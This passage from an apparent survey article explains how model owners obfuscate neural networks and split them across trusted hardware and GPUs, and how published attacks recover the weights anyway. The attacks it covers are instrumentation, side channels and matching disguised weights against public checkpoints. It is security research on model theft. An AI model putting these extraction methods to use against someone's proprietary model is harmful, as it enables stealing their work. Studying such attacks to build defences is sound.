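The last result is no better than guessing and a much bigger loss than ObfuNAS achieved, but it probably exaggerates the protection. An attacker who finds an implausibly long chain of layers has good reason to suspect DNNCloak and try shorter networks. The number of consistent architectures is also a weak guide to security, because most are unlike anything an engineer would build.

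In a simulation, the protected networks took an average of 0.86 times as many memory cycles as unprotected ones. The saving comes from pruning, which removes the smallest 40% of the weights and would speed up an unprotected network too. Without pruning, the protected networks took 1.26 times as many cycles.

*NeuroPlug* (2024) tested NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak against an attack based on memory accesses. It used Fisher information, which measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For the amount of memory traffic, the score was 0.658 under NeurObfuscator and 0.038 under DNNCloak, so DNNCloak, the hardware design, concealed far more. However, the paper also reports that attackers can break DNNCloak by using timing or knowledge of how the defence works. The paper's own design scored 0.057, and neither kind of attack reportedly works against it.

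Another approach, used in *DNN-Alias* (2023), is to balance the layers so that they resemble one another, because attacks such as DeepSniffer rely on each type of layer having its own pattern of computation and memory use.

### Shuffling the work while the network runs

The owner can also change the order of the work every time the network runs. One method moves the data to random memory addresses. Che and Wang point out that this does not hide the boundaries between layers, because each layer still has to read what the previous layer wrote. Adding a few false links does not help much, because the real links carry far more data.

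Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic protocol, provides stronger protection. It keeps remapping addresses and adds dummy accesses, so an observer cannot tell which data the program is using. According to Hu and colleagues, it can increase memory bandwidth use tenfold, which is impractical for GPUs.

Another method shuffles the order in which the processor computes the neurons of a layer. It defends against power analysis, in which an attacker measures a chip's power use at the same moment in many runs and looks for the weight that best explains the differences. If a layer has 100 neurons in random order, the processor is computing the target neuron at that moment in only 1% of the runs, so the attacker needs many more measurements. But the layer still takes as long as 100 neurons require, so this kind of shuffling protects the weights more than the architecture.

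The shuffling routine can leak information too, and researchers had attacked it directly by 2025. The usual routine, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To pick that item, a simple implementation divides a random number by the number of items left and keeps the remainder. If the chip's power use during the division reveals the remainder, the attacker can work out the shuffled order and put the measurements back in sequence. The owner therefore has to protect the shuffling as carefully as the network.

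Randomness has not rescued every cheap defence. *Double Strike* (2026) breaks side-channel defences that compute a network's results only approximately.

Protecting the trace may not be enough if the attacker can also query the network. The breaklines of a ReLU network bend and cross in ways that reveal its structure, and an attacker can locate them by choosing inputs and examining the exact outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) notes that Daniely and Granot showed in 2023 how to copy the function of any ReLU network with one hidden layer without knowing its architecture. Almost all attacks of this kind on deeper networks assume the attacker knows the architecture. If researchers remove that assumption, hiding the architecture will do little to stop a thief who has access to raw outputs. Hiding it helps even less when the owner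 fine-tuned a public model, since the attacker can try the few likely architectures.

### Scrambling the model file in an app

Besides the model file, an app contains a software library that runs it. If the file is in TensorFlow Lite, a common format on Android, free tools can read it and rebuild the model in an editable format. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, wrote a tool that changes the file and the library together. It combines five methods:

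- Renaming gives every layer a meaningless name. A convolution might become "Tozwyu", and another convolution gets a different name.
- Parameter encapsulation moves the weights from the model file into the compiled code of the library.
- Structure obfuscation replaces the true size of each layer's output with a false one, for example by giving every layer the same size.
- Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers.
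- Extra-layer injection adds false layers, which have little or no work to do.

The modified library performs the real calculation and ignores the false information, so the padding requires much less computation than dummy neurons, which the processor has to compute. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues tested ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from real apps. Each model gave exactly the same outputs as before on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds, and memory use rose by about 20%. The apps also grew by 3 to 60 megabytes because every renamed layer needs its own code in the library.

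The ten original models had 510 layers in total, with 50 different type names, while the disguised models had 510 different names. The disguised files no longer contained the weights, and they shrank to a few kilobytes.

False connections also make it harder to find a public model with the same structure. Before obfuscation, the fruit recogniser's structure had a similarity of 0.98 to MobileNet, a public image network, and the skin cancer model's had 0.99. Adding 30 shortcuts and 30 layers reduced the two models' similarity to their original structures to 0.48 and 0.59. Larger models needed more padding. MiDaS, which estimates distances in photographs, still had a similarity of 0.92. The objection in ObfuNAS applies here too, because a low similarity score does not show that an attacker has lost anything useful.

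### Recovering the model as it runs

As with an encrypted model, the correct weights are in memory while ModelObfuscator's library runs the network. An attacker can copy them then by using instrumentation, which means inserting extra code into a running program to record or change what it does. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, built a tool called DLModelExplorer that attacks disguised TensorFlow Lite models in this way:

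1. It runs the model on made-up inputs and traces which functions the library calls. The random names help here, because the library uses a layer's name to find its code. A layer named "wripyx" leads directly to the function that computes it.
2. It adds code at the point where the library loads a layer's weights into memory, and copies them. The loading process is the same for all types of layer and the original library is open source, so the attacker knows what to look for.
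3. It changes each function to see whether the layer matters. If a layer returns its input unchanged, or has no effect on the next layer's result, the tool marks it as false.
4. It compares each remaining layer's inputs, weights and outputs to work out whether it is a convolution, a pooling layer or something else.

The attacker does not need to understand most of the compiled code. False sizes and shortcuts are even easier to remove, because the attacker can watch the data that moves between layers. TensorFlow Lite includes a function that reports the real sizes.

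DLModelExplorer recovered at least 98.76% of the weights and identified false layers with at least 99.87% accuracy. Renaming, encapsulation and extra layers therefore stop someone who only reads the file, but give almost no protection against someone who can run the app under instrumentation. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues had recommended ordinary code obfuscation for the library. This might slow the attacker down, but the correct weights would still appear in memory.

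MindSpore, another AI framework, has a feature that requires an extra argument to restore the correct calculation. The app has to supply this argument, so an attacker can find it by unpacking the app and following its calls to the library.

DynaMO tries to prevent the correct values from appearing. It picks pairs of layers at random, changes the weights of the earlier layer and adjusts the later one to compensate. This makes both the weights and the intermediate results wrong. In the two-neuron network from the earlier examples, the owner can triple all the hidden weights and divide the output weights by three. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons then compute 21 and 6 instead of 7 and 2. The answer is still 21/3 + 6 × 5/3 = 17, but instrumentation reveals neither the original weights nor the original intermediate results.

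Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that DynaMO greatly improves security over the earlier methods and adds negligible overhead. It also leaves no separate recovery step for an attacker to find. But its changes resemble the scaling symmetries of a self-contained disguise and have the same weakness. If the later layer's weights cancel the change exactly, an attacker who copies both layers' weights has a working model and can remove simple scaling by canonicalization. DynaMO may still frustrate an attacker who wants the original weights or the true results of a single layer.

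A thief who wants only a usable copy does not need to recover the original architecture. To make the copied weights useless by themselves, the owner has to run part of the computation where instrumentation cannot reach it, for example in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

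## How do schemes that keep a secret key in trusted hardware work?

A self-contained obfuscated model has to include whatever undoes the obfuscation, so a thief can run the file as it is. An owner with a trusted execution environment (TEE) can instead keep that part in the TEE as a secret key. Without the key, the weights in the file compute the wrong function.

With the key, the owner can also use scaling factors that the activation function would otherwise rule out, including negative ones in a ReLU network. Each layer can have its own unrelated key.

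### One layer, step by step

The hidden layer of the two-neuron example has a weight matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 2). For the input X = (1, 1), the correct result is XW = (7, 2). Suppose the key consists of a scaling D, with −2 and 5 on its diagonal, and a permutation Π that swaps the two columns.

1. **Obfuscate.** The owner or the TEE computes W* = WDΠ. Scaling gives the rows (−6, 0) and (−8, 10), and swapping the columns gives (0, −6) and (10, −8).
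2. **Compute.** The GPU multiplies X by W* and returns (10, −14).
3. **Recover.** The TEE swaps the two numbers back, which gives (−14, 10), and divides them by −2 and 5. The result is (7, 2).

The TEE then applies ReLU and prepares the next layer's input. Without the key, ReLU would turn (10, −14) into (10, 0). Even with the true output weights, 1 and 5, the network would then produce 10 instead of 17.

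Canonicalization cannot undo this scaling. The attacker sees the weight vectors (0, 10) and (−6, −8), which both have length 10. In a self-contained disguise, the outgoing weights would compensate for any change in length. Here the outgoing weights have a separate key, so nothing in the file shows that the original lengths were 2 and 5.

### Hiding the inputs

An attacker who can observe the GPU could work out the key if the GPU also received the true inputs of every layer. Suppose the GPU returns (10, −14) and then receives (7, 2) as the next layer's input. Dividing 10 by 2 and −14 by 7 gives the scaling factors, 5 and −2, and a second input would confirm which numbers to pair.

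Many designs therefore use a one-time pad, adding fresh random numbers R to the input. If R is (4, −2), the GPU receives (5, −1) and returns (−10, −22). The TEE undoes the swap and the scaling to get (11, −2), then subtracts RW = (4, −4), which leaves (7, 2). RW does not depend on the user's input, so the owner or the TEE can compute it in advance. This precomputed noise can become a weakness if the TEE reuses it.

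The method does not suit the attention scores, which are products of queries and keys. Both depend on the user's input, so the TEE cannot prepare the correction in advance. According to Wang and colleagues, removing the random numbers would take as much work as computing the scores.

A dishonest GPU could also return false results. To check a result Y, the TEE can choose a secret random vector v, compute W*v in advance, and compare Yv with X(W*v). This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

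### Why recovery has to be cheap

Let n be the width of the layer and l the number of tokens. Computing XW takes n²·l multiplications, or about 75 million for a 768 by 768 matrix and 128 tokens. Handling each number in the result once takes only n·l operations, or 98,304. Using the GPU reduces the TEE's work only if recovery takes close to n·l operations.

This limit rules out the most obvious disguise, adding a random number to every weight. If G is the matrix of random numbers, the GPU returns X(W + G) and the TEE has to subtract XG. But computing XG takes n²·l multiplications, as many as computing XW. Zhou and colleagues call this construction secure but self-defeating.

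A mask with a simpler structure needs little computation in the TEE. A sparse mask S has few non-zero entries, and the TEE can skip the zeros. A low-rank mask L is the product ABᵀ of two narrow matrices with r columns each. The TEE first computes XA, which has only r numbers per token, and then multiplies the result by Bᵀ.

Zhou and colleagues timed recovery for a 768 by 768 layer and 768 tokens. The table also gives the number of multiplications or divisions per token:

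| Change to the weights | Obfuscated weights | Recovery | Operations per token | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | WΠ | Reorder the results | 0 | 4.12 ms |
| Scaling | WD | Divide the results | 768 | 0.87 ms |
| Sparse mask | W + S | Subtract XS | 5,898 if 1% of entries are non-zero | 7.43 ms |
| Low-rank mask, r = 2 | W + ABᵀ | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ | 3,072 | 5.93 ms |
| Dense mask | W + G | Subtract XG | 589,824 | – |

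Permutation needs no arithmetic but took longer than scaling, presumably because the TEE has to move every number to a new place in memory.

### Schemes that scale or shuffle

*Soter* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses the simplest key, a single secret number μ. It multiplies a layer's weights by μ, so W* = μW, and the TEE divides the layer's output by μ. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves their relative sizes visible. Soter therefore also keeps some layers entirely inside the TEE, about 20% in the versions other researchers have tested.

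TSQP (2025) is for quantized networks. The GPU gets the integer weights, W* = W/s, and the TEE keeps the scale factor s and multiplies the GPU's result by it. The owner first retrains the network so that its weights differ from those of the public checkpoint. Wang and colleagues note that this makes training take much more computation, and that the network loses accuracy if the weights differ too much.

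Tempo (2024), originally a scheme for training networks in the cloud, combines scaling factors with a permutation. Wang and colleagues analyze it as having the form W* = WDΠ, as in the example above.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, use only permutations, but choose them so that the TEE rarely has to step in. Within one transformer block, they change the weights as for a rotation of the hidden state, but with a permutation Π in place of the rotation Q:

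W_Q → ΠᵀW_Q and W_O → W_OΠ

If the hidden state enters the attention layer in the order Π, the layer returns its result in the same order. If the whole network used one order, a thief could run the disguised network on its own. TransLinkGuard uses a different order for each block, so one block's output is in the wrong order for the next.

The TEE changes the order during the feed-forward layer. After the activation function, it adds a one-time pad to the numbers, shuffles them and sends them to the GPU, which multiplies them by the second weight matrix. The TEE then removes the pad's effect and puts the result in the order the next block expects. According to Li, Xie and colleagues, the TEE performs between 0.01% and 0.07% of the model's arithmetic.

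### Schemes that add a mask

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) adds changes S to very few of the original weights W, giving the obfuscated weights W* = W + S. In one ResNet-18 image network, changing 275 of more than 11 million weights reduced accuracy on a ten-class task from 93.07% to 10%, no better than guessing. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights reduced it only to about 91%.

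To find such damaging changes, a trained controller picked the most important filters (the weights of individual channels) in each layer. Their new values were then set through training and kept within the normal range of the model's weights so that the changes would not stand out.

The TEE must store the locations of the changed weights, but it needs only one constant in place of their original values. This is because NNSplitter only changes weights that are very close to that constant, which was −0.0012 for this network. When the TEE uses the constant for all 275 changed weights, the network's accuracy returns to 93.07%.

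*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses a mask that changes every weight. The GPU also computes the mask's contribution, so the TEE only has to subtract it. For example, suppose a neuron has the weight vector (3, 4), the scaling factor 2 and the mask vector (1, −2). Its obfuscated weight vector is 2 × (3, 4) + (1, −2) = (7, 6). The GPU also receives (1, −2) as if it were another neuron's weight vector. For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 13 and −1, and the TEE computes (13 − (−1)) / 2 = 7.

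Several neurons share each mask vector, which limits the extra work for the GPU. In one configuration, a layer with 64 filters grows to 76, so 12 mask filters serve all 64 originals. If F holds the mask filters and F′ repeats them as needed, the obfuscated layer is

W* = [WD + F′, F]Π

The permutation hides which columns are masks, but the masks are no longer confined to the TEE. Zhou and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker extra information.

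A MobileNet protected by ShadowNet gave the same top label as the original for 99.02% of 50,000 photographs, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Rounding after the scaling and subtraction probably explains most of the differences.

### Mixing columns at a higher cost

Scaling and shuffling leave each weight vector on its original line, so an attacker can match it with a public checkpoint. GroupCover (2024) avoids this by dividing the columns of W into k groups, replacing each column with a combination of the columns in its group, and then shuffling the result.

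If the weight vectors are a = (3, 4) and b = (0, 2), the owner could send the GPU a + b = (3, 6) and a + 2b = (3, 8). For the input (1, 1), the GPU returns 9 and 11. The TEE subtracts to find b's result, 11 − 9 = 2, and then a's result, 9 − 2 = 7.

GroupCover mixes columns in large groups, which take more work to unmix than pairs. Recovery takes n²·l/k operations, where k is the number of groups, so with four groups the TEE does a quarter as much work as the original multiplication. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their experiments because of this overhead.

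### Fixed and refreshed keys

If the key is fixed, the owner can obfuscate the weights once, before shipping the model, as in TransLinkGuard, NNSplitter and TSQP. A scheme can still combine a fixed weight key with fresh one-time pads. TransLinkGuard, for example, uses the same permutations for every request but new random numbers each time.

Soter and several newer schemes refresh the key, so the TEE periodically gives the GPU a new version of W*. Each refresh changes the whole matrix and takes at least n² operations, but the TEE can spread this work over many requests. Refreshing is meant to limit how many results an attacker can collect under one key.

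However, changing the key more often can weaken a scheme. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing differently disguised copies of a matrix can make its weights easier to recover.

### Measured overheads

Wang and colleagues compared several designs on a computer with Intel SGX and an ordinary GPU. Their reference point was Slalom, which divides the work between the TEE and the GPU in the same way but does not disguise the weights. The other rows show inference time relative to Slalom:

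| Design | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | 227 ms | 485 ms | 4,341 ms |
| TSQP | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.01× |
| ShadowNet | 1.34× | 1.38× | 1.39× |
| Whole network in the TEE | 3.42× | 3.67× | 5.36× |

ShadowNet took 34% to 39% longer than an unobfuscated split, while TSQP added almost no time because its TEE only multiplies by a scale factor. Both were much faster than running the whole network in the TEE. Shen and colleagues report in *Soter* that their scheme runs about as fast as earlier designs that split a network between a TEE and a GPU.

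The overhead is larger when compared with a network that uses no TEE. On a phone development board, Sun and colleagues found that ShadowNet increased inference time by 61% for AlexNet and 221% for ResNet-44. ResNet-44 had to switch between the TEE and the rest of the system 44 times. For MobileNet, loading new one-time pads took about 200 of the 284 extra milliseconds. Using the board's GPU made three of the protected networks only 9% to 13% faster and slowed ResNet-44.

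Counting arithmetic operations misses such delays. Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure TransLinkGuard's running time. In a prototype by Zhou and colleagues that combined all four lightweight operations, one BERT-Base block took 856 milliseconds. Recovery took 467 milliseconds, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 321, and the GPU's computation took about 5. The TEE ran Python code, so a better implementation could probably reduce the total considerably.

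### Every cheap combination has the same form

A designer might hope to make a scheme stronger by stacking many cheap operations, for example by shuffling, adding a mask, scaling and shuffling again. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that this never produces anything fundamentally new. Any efficient combination of permutations, scalings, sparse masks and low-rank masks can be written as

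W* = (W + S + L)DΠ

The proof rewrites the operations in a standard order, using a few rules:

- Two scalings in a row equal one scaling, and two permutations equal one permutation.
- A permutation followed by a scaling equals a different scaling followed by the same permutation: ΠD = D′Π. For example, swapping two columns and then doubling the first has the same effect as doubling the second and then swapping them.
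- Scaling or shuffling a masked matrix does the same to the mask: (W + L)D = WD + LD, for instance. A low-rank mask stays low-rank and a sparse mask stays sparse.
- Two sparse masks add up to one sparse mask, with at most the combined number of non-zero entries. Two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of theirs.

Suppose a designer shuffles W, adds a low-rank mask, scales the result, adds a sparse mask and shuffles again. Multiplying out the brackets gives

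((WΠ₁ + L₁)D₁ + S₁)Π₂ = WΠ₁D₁Π₂ + L₁D₁Π₂ + S₁Π₂

The last two terms are still a low-rank mask and a sparse mask, which can be called L₂ and S₂. In the first term, Π₁D₁ becomes D₁′Π₁, and the two permutations merge into Π = Π₁Π₂. With D = D₁′, the whole expression is

WDΠ + L₂ + S₂ = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S = S₂(DΠ)⁻¹ and L = L₂(DΠ)⁻¹. The inverse exists because no scaling factor is zero, and it only rescales and reorders the columns of the masks.

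Ten rounds of shuffling and scaling are thus equivalent to one round with a different key. Extra masks can add non-zero entries or raise the rank, but these also make recovery more expensive, so the cost limit restricts them. Most of the published schemes use only part of the common form. Zhou and colleagues' classification also includes LoRO and ArrowCloak, two schemes from 2025 that add low-rank masks:

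| Scheme | Parts of the common form | Weight key |
|---|---|---|
| Soter | D, with equal factors | Refreshed |
| TSQP | D | Fixed |
| TransLinkGuard | Π | Fixed |
| NNSplitter | S | Fixed |
| LoRO | L | Refreshed |
| ArrowCloak | L, D and Π | Refreshed |

Tempo also fits, with D and Π. TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of some matrices instead of the columns, but the same argument applies with rows and columns swapped.

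The theorem describes only what these operations can produce. It does not show that the result is hard to break, although Zhou and colleagues call the common form a "security boundary". They also built an attack, called Collapse, that works on the full form and therefore threatens every scheme in the table.

A scheme outside the family needs a different kind of operation. GroupCover mixes columns, which takes a lot of computation. ShadowNet is closer to the family, since the 12 mask filters in the earlier example give its mask a rank of at most 12. But that rank grows with the width of the layer, and the TEE can handle it only because the GPU computes the mask's contribution. Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns in pairs, which keeps recovery near n·l operations, and also mixing the rows of the same matrix.

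## How does a public pretrained model reveal the shuffling?

An attacker with the right public checkpoint can match each disguised weight vector to the public vector it came from, because the two still point in almost the same direction. Fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weight vectors, and shuffling and scaling do not change it at all.

### Matching two columns

Suppose one layer of the public checkpoint has the weight vectors (3, 4) and (0, 2). Fine-tuning on private data changes them to (3.1, 4) and (0.1, 2). The owner then doubles the first vector, halves the second and swaps them. The GPU receives (0.05, 1) and (6.2, 8), and the TEE keeps the scaling factors and the original order secret.

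The attacker computes the cosine similarity of every public vector with every exposed one:

| | Exposed (0.05, 1) | Exposed (6.2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Public (3, 4) | 0.829 | 0.9999 |
| Public (0, 2) | 0.9988 | 0.790 |

The correct pairs score above 0.998 and the wrong ones below 0.83, which reveals the swap.

The attacker estimates the scaling by assuming that fine-tuning also hardly changed the vectors' lengths. The public vector (3, 4) has length 5 and its match has length 10.12, so the attacker multiplies the match by 5/10.12. This gives (3.06, 3.95), close to the private vector (3.1, 4). The same step turns (0.05, 1) into (0.10, 2.00).

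The recovered vectors are rescaled copies of the exposed vectors rather than the public ones, so they have exactly the same directions as the private vectors. This means they keep most of what the model learned from the private data. Only their lengths are slightly wrong, and a little training can correct those.

A TEE can also use negative scaling factors, which reverse an exposed vector's direction. Its similarity to the correct public vector is then close to −1, so the attacker ignores the sign when matching and restores it afterwards. If a scheme shuffles the rows of a matrix, as TransLinkGuard sometimes does, the attacker compares rows instead of columns.

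Refreshing the key does not prevent this attack, since the attacker can match any single version of the weights without knowing the earlier keys.

### Why the directions survive

Wang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning turned the weight vectors of three models on four datasets. They used the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The table also gives the corresponding angles:

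| Public vector compared with a private one | Average cosine distance | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| The one it came from | 0.0006 | 2° |
| The next closest | 0.80 | 78° |
| A random one | 0.995 | 90° |

The gap is much wider than in the two-column example because real weight vectors have hundreds of entries. When two vectors of that size are unrelated, the positive and negative products of their entries largely cancel, so the vectors are almost perpendicular. For random vectors with 768 entries, the cosine similarity is typically about 0.04 from zero.

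Fine-tuning turns the vectors so little because the private model relies on the public model's general abilities, which large changes would damage. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that a matrix whose rank is as low as 0.5% of the original's can be enough to describe the changes.

The TEE has to undo the disguise with little computation, so most designers only move or rescale whole columns, which keeps their directions the same. Wang and colleagues proposed their own scheme, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions by adding a mask to the columns.

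### Why the number of orderings does not help

A layer with 768 columns has 768! possible orders, or about 2⁶²⁵⁹. A common type of encryption key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, which is already too many to search. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) notes that the designers of PermLLM and KV-Cloak, two schemes that shuffle data while a model runs, cite the number of orderings as a barrier to brute force.

That number overstates the attacker's work, because the attacker can identify each column of a shuffled matrix separately instead of guessing the whole order at once. This requires comparing only 768 × 768 = 589,824 pairs of columns. With a good encryption key, by contrast, an attacker can't tell when a guess is partly right.

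Each comparison takes 768 multiplications, so all of them together take about 453 million, or roughly 2²⁹. The GPU does the same number of multiplications when it runs the layer on a text of 768 tokens.

The attacker can then choose the closest public vector for each exposed one, as Wang and colleagues do. Occasionally two exposed vectors might choose the same public vector. Suppose the similarities are as follows:

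| | Public A | Public B |
|---|---|---|
| First exposed vector | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Second exposed vector | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Both exposed vectors are closest to A, so matching each to its closest vector would use A twice. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by assigning the first to B and the second to A, for a total of 1.83 instead of 1.30. With 768 columns, it takes about 768³ steps, again about 453 million. With gaps as wide as those Wang and colleagues measured, two vectors should rarely have the same closest match.

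The matching takes seconds in practice. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes an attack that also has to remove a mask before using the Hungarian algorithm, and the entire attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds on a machine with a 16-core processor and one GPU.

### Removing ShadowNet's masks

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used a public model to attack ShadowNet, which sends its masks to the GPU along with the masked filters. The masks vary much more than the weights, so the attacker can tell whether a mask is still present.

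Suppose two filters, (3, 4) and (0, 2), share the mask (50, −80), and other filters use the mask (−90, 30). The GPU receives (53, −76), (50, −78) and both masks, in an unknown order. The attacker subtracts every vector from every other one. Three kinds of result can occur:

- Subtracting the right mask reveals a filter: (53, −76) − (50, −80) = (3, 4).
- Subtracting two filters with the same mask gives their difference: (53, −76) − (50, −78) = (3, 2).
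- Subtracting vectors with different masks leaves large numbers: (53, −76) − (−90, 30) = (143, −106).

Zhang and colleagues kept a result only if the variance of its entries was below 0.01. This removed the masks but left some differences between filters, which they say are easy to discard. One way would be to discard any result that doesn't resemble a public filter. A layer with 64 filters and 12 masks has only 2,850 pairs to subtract.

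They gave each recovered filter the position of the nearest public filter by straight-line distance. More than 95% of the positions were correct. They then fine-tuned the recovered model on labelled examples.

Straight-line distance works here because the attacked version of ShadowNet did not scale the filters. With scaling, the nearest public vector could be the wrong match. For example, halving the private vector (3.1, 4) gives (1.55, 2), which is 2.47 away from its public original (3, 4) but only 1.55 away from (0, 2). Cosine similarity would still find the right match because it does not depend on length.

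The team tested the attack on three image networks, each with four datasets. In 10 of the 12 cases, the surrogate's accuracy was within five percentage points of what an attacker achieved with exposed weights. Both exceptions involved AlexNet, whose surrogate reached 35.98% on one dataset, compared with 76.55% for exposed weights and 15.26% for the black-box baseline.

Zhang and colleagues report that the surrogates' average accuracy was 4.28 times the black-box baseline, the same ratio as with exposed weights. But the 12 ratios calculated from their table average about 4.0. The attack still removed most of ShadowNet's protection, though somewhat less than the published average suggests.

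### ArrowMatch

In 2025, Wang and colleagues turned direction matching into a general attack called ArrowMatch. It has two stages:

1. For every exposed vector, find the public vector with the smallest cosine distance and move the exposed vector to that position.
2. Rescale each exposed vector to the length of its public match, then fine-tune the resulting model on a small labelled set.

The first stage needs no queries to the protected model. The second uses a dataset less than 1% the size of the owner's training set. For a training set of 50,000 photographs in 100 classes, that means fewer than five photographs per class on average.

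Such a small amount of data can be enough because, after matching, a 768 by 768 matrix has only 768 uncertain lengths. Its 589,824 weights are otherwise in place.

The team attacked five schemes: Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. The target models were ViT-Base, BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL. The seven datasets covered three image tasks and four text tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Not every model suited every dataset, so the team tested 12 combinations of model and task.

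Some of the results for TransLinkGuard, in per cent:

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Disguised weights, fine-tuned directly | ArrowMatch | Exposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, recognising 100 kinds of image | 44.08 | 5.37 | 89.89 | 92.76 |
| ViT-Base, recognising 101 kinds of food | 36.25 | 2.38 | 85.56 | 91.49 |
| BERT-Base, judging whether a text is positive | 55.28 | 50.92 | 91.74 | 91.86 |
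| GPT2-Base, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 42.64 | 33.96 | 81.15 | 81.15 |
| GPT2-XL, judging whether a text is positive | 66.97 | 50.92 | 94.95 | 94.95 |

Across all five schemes, the surrogates averaged 1.67 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 for exposed weights. In 53 of the 60 combinations of scheme, model and task, ArrowMatch came within five percentage points of the accuracy with exposed weights. Five of the seven exceptions were on the food dataset.

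Wang and colleagues also checked each stage separately on ViT-Base, BERT-Base and GPT2-Base. The first stage put at least 99.98% of the vectors in the right position for ViT-Base, and all of them for the two language models. After the second stage, the lengths were at least 98.19% accurate on average.

ViT-Base on the food dataset had the lowest figures for both stages. The owner had fine-tuned it with a learning rate at least 30 times higher than the rates for BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, which probably changed its weights more. Almost every position was still correct, which suggests that the remaining loss of accuracy came mostly from the lengths.

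Soter hides a fifth of the weights completely by keeping them in the TEE, but this made little difference. Its average ratio was 1.68, no lower than TransLinkGuard's. The attacker has a public version of every missing layer and can fine-tune it along with the recovered layers.

Other teams have found the same weakness. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, describes an attack that also recovers the order by using the Hungarian algorithm on a table of similarities. It finds a scaling factor by comparing the variance of the disguised weights with that of the public weights. Tripling every weight in a layer, for example, multiplies the variance by nine. The paper reports that stealing attacks on existing schemes reached 3.37 times the black-box level.

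Zhou and colleagues included cosine matching in their attack, Collapse, and tested it on newer language models. Against TransLinkGuard, their surrogate of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 89.65% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 91.41% with exposed weights and 72.36% for the black-box baseline.

### Why the schemes had looked safe

According to Wang and colleagues, the TransLinkGuard, TSQP and Tempo papers all tested their schemes by fine-tuning the disguised weights directly. Surrogates built this way averaged only 0.64 times the black-box baseline in Wang and colleagues' experiments, and between 0.63 and 0.66 times in Zhou and colleagues'.

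Such a surrogate performs badly because it has no TEE to restore the order and scale of each layer's results. Every layer receives numbers in the wrong positions, and errors build up through the network. A few hundred labelled examples are far too few to retrain the model for a new arrangement. The public checkpoint lacks the private training, but each layer's results have the order and scale that the next layer was trained on.

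Some of these surrogates seem to have learned nothing. Four of them scored exactly 50.92% at judging whether a text is positive, probably because they gave the same answer for every text.

The test therefore measures how useful the disguised weights are to an attacker who doesn't try to undo the disguise. It cannot detect information that is still present but in the wrong place. In the two-column example, (0.05, 1) and (6.2, 8) are useless if the attacker loads them in that order, but they still contain both private directions in full.

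### Models fine-tuned with LoRA

Many developers fine-tune large models with LoRA, which leaves the public weights W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, B and A. The private weights are W + BA. At rank 16, LoRA trains 24,576 numbers for a 768 by 768 matrix instead of 589,824.

Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on three models fine-tuned this way with rank 16. The ranges, in per cent, cover the same five schemes:

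| Model | Black-box baseline | ArrowMatch | Exposed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 47.16 | 81.95–85.33 | 92.65 |
| BERT-Base | 60.32 | 89.56–90.37 | 90.37 |
| GPT2-Base | 49.20 | 87.16–87.39 | 88.30 |

The average ratios were between 1.66 and 1.70, compared with 1.75 for exposed weights, so LoRA did not meaningfully protect the language models. ViT-Base again had a gap of at least seven points, but its surrogates were still far more accurate than the black-box baseline.

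### Where the matching could fail

ArrowMatch requires a public model from which the private one was derived. If the owner trained the private model from scratch, the attacker has nothing to match it against, unless the owner later publishes an earlier version. Attackers may also have other methods. For instance, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* recovers secret permutations by exploiting reused noise.

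Heavy retraining could also weaken the match, but only if it changed the weights a great deal. The next closest public vector is 78° away, so a private vector would have to turn almost 40° straight towards it before the attacker matched it to the wrong one. Training is unlikely to do this to many vectors.

TSQP trains the private weights to differ from the public ones as far as accuracy allows. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings within that limit, but ArrowMatch still reached 1.64 times the black-box baseline.

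The gap between TSQP's surrogate and exposed weights was largest with ViT-Base on the food dataset, where the surrogate reached 81.83% and exposed weights reached 91.49%. TSQP's advantage over the other four schemes was largest with GPT2-Base on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where its surrogate reached 73.29% and theirs all reached at least 79.93%.

The largest models in these experiments, GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B, have about 1.5 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on only one task. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion. But size alone probably offers little protection, because weight vectors in wider layers have more entries, which brings unrelated vectors even closer to perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm would take about 1,200 times as many steps for 8,192 columns as for 768, which is still practical.

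A more serious gap in the evidence is that both Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues measured success by accuracy on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. A surrogate with small errors in its weights might still choose the right label but write worse text than the original, and neither team tested this.

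## Does adding a mask to the weights stop the matching?

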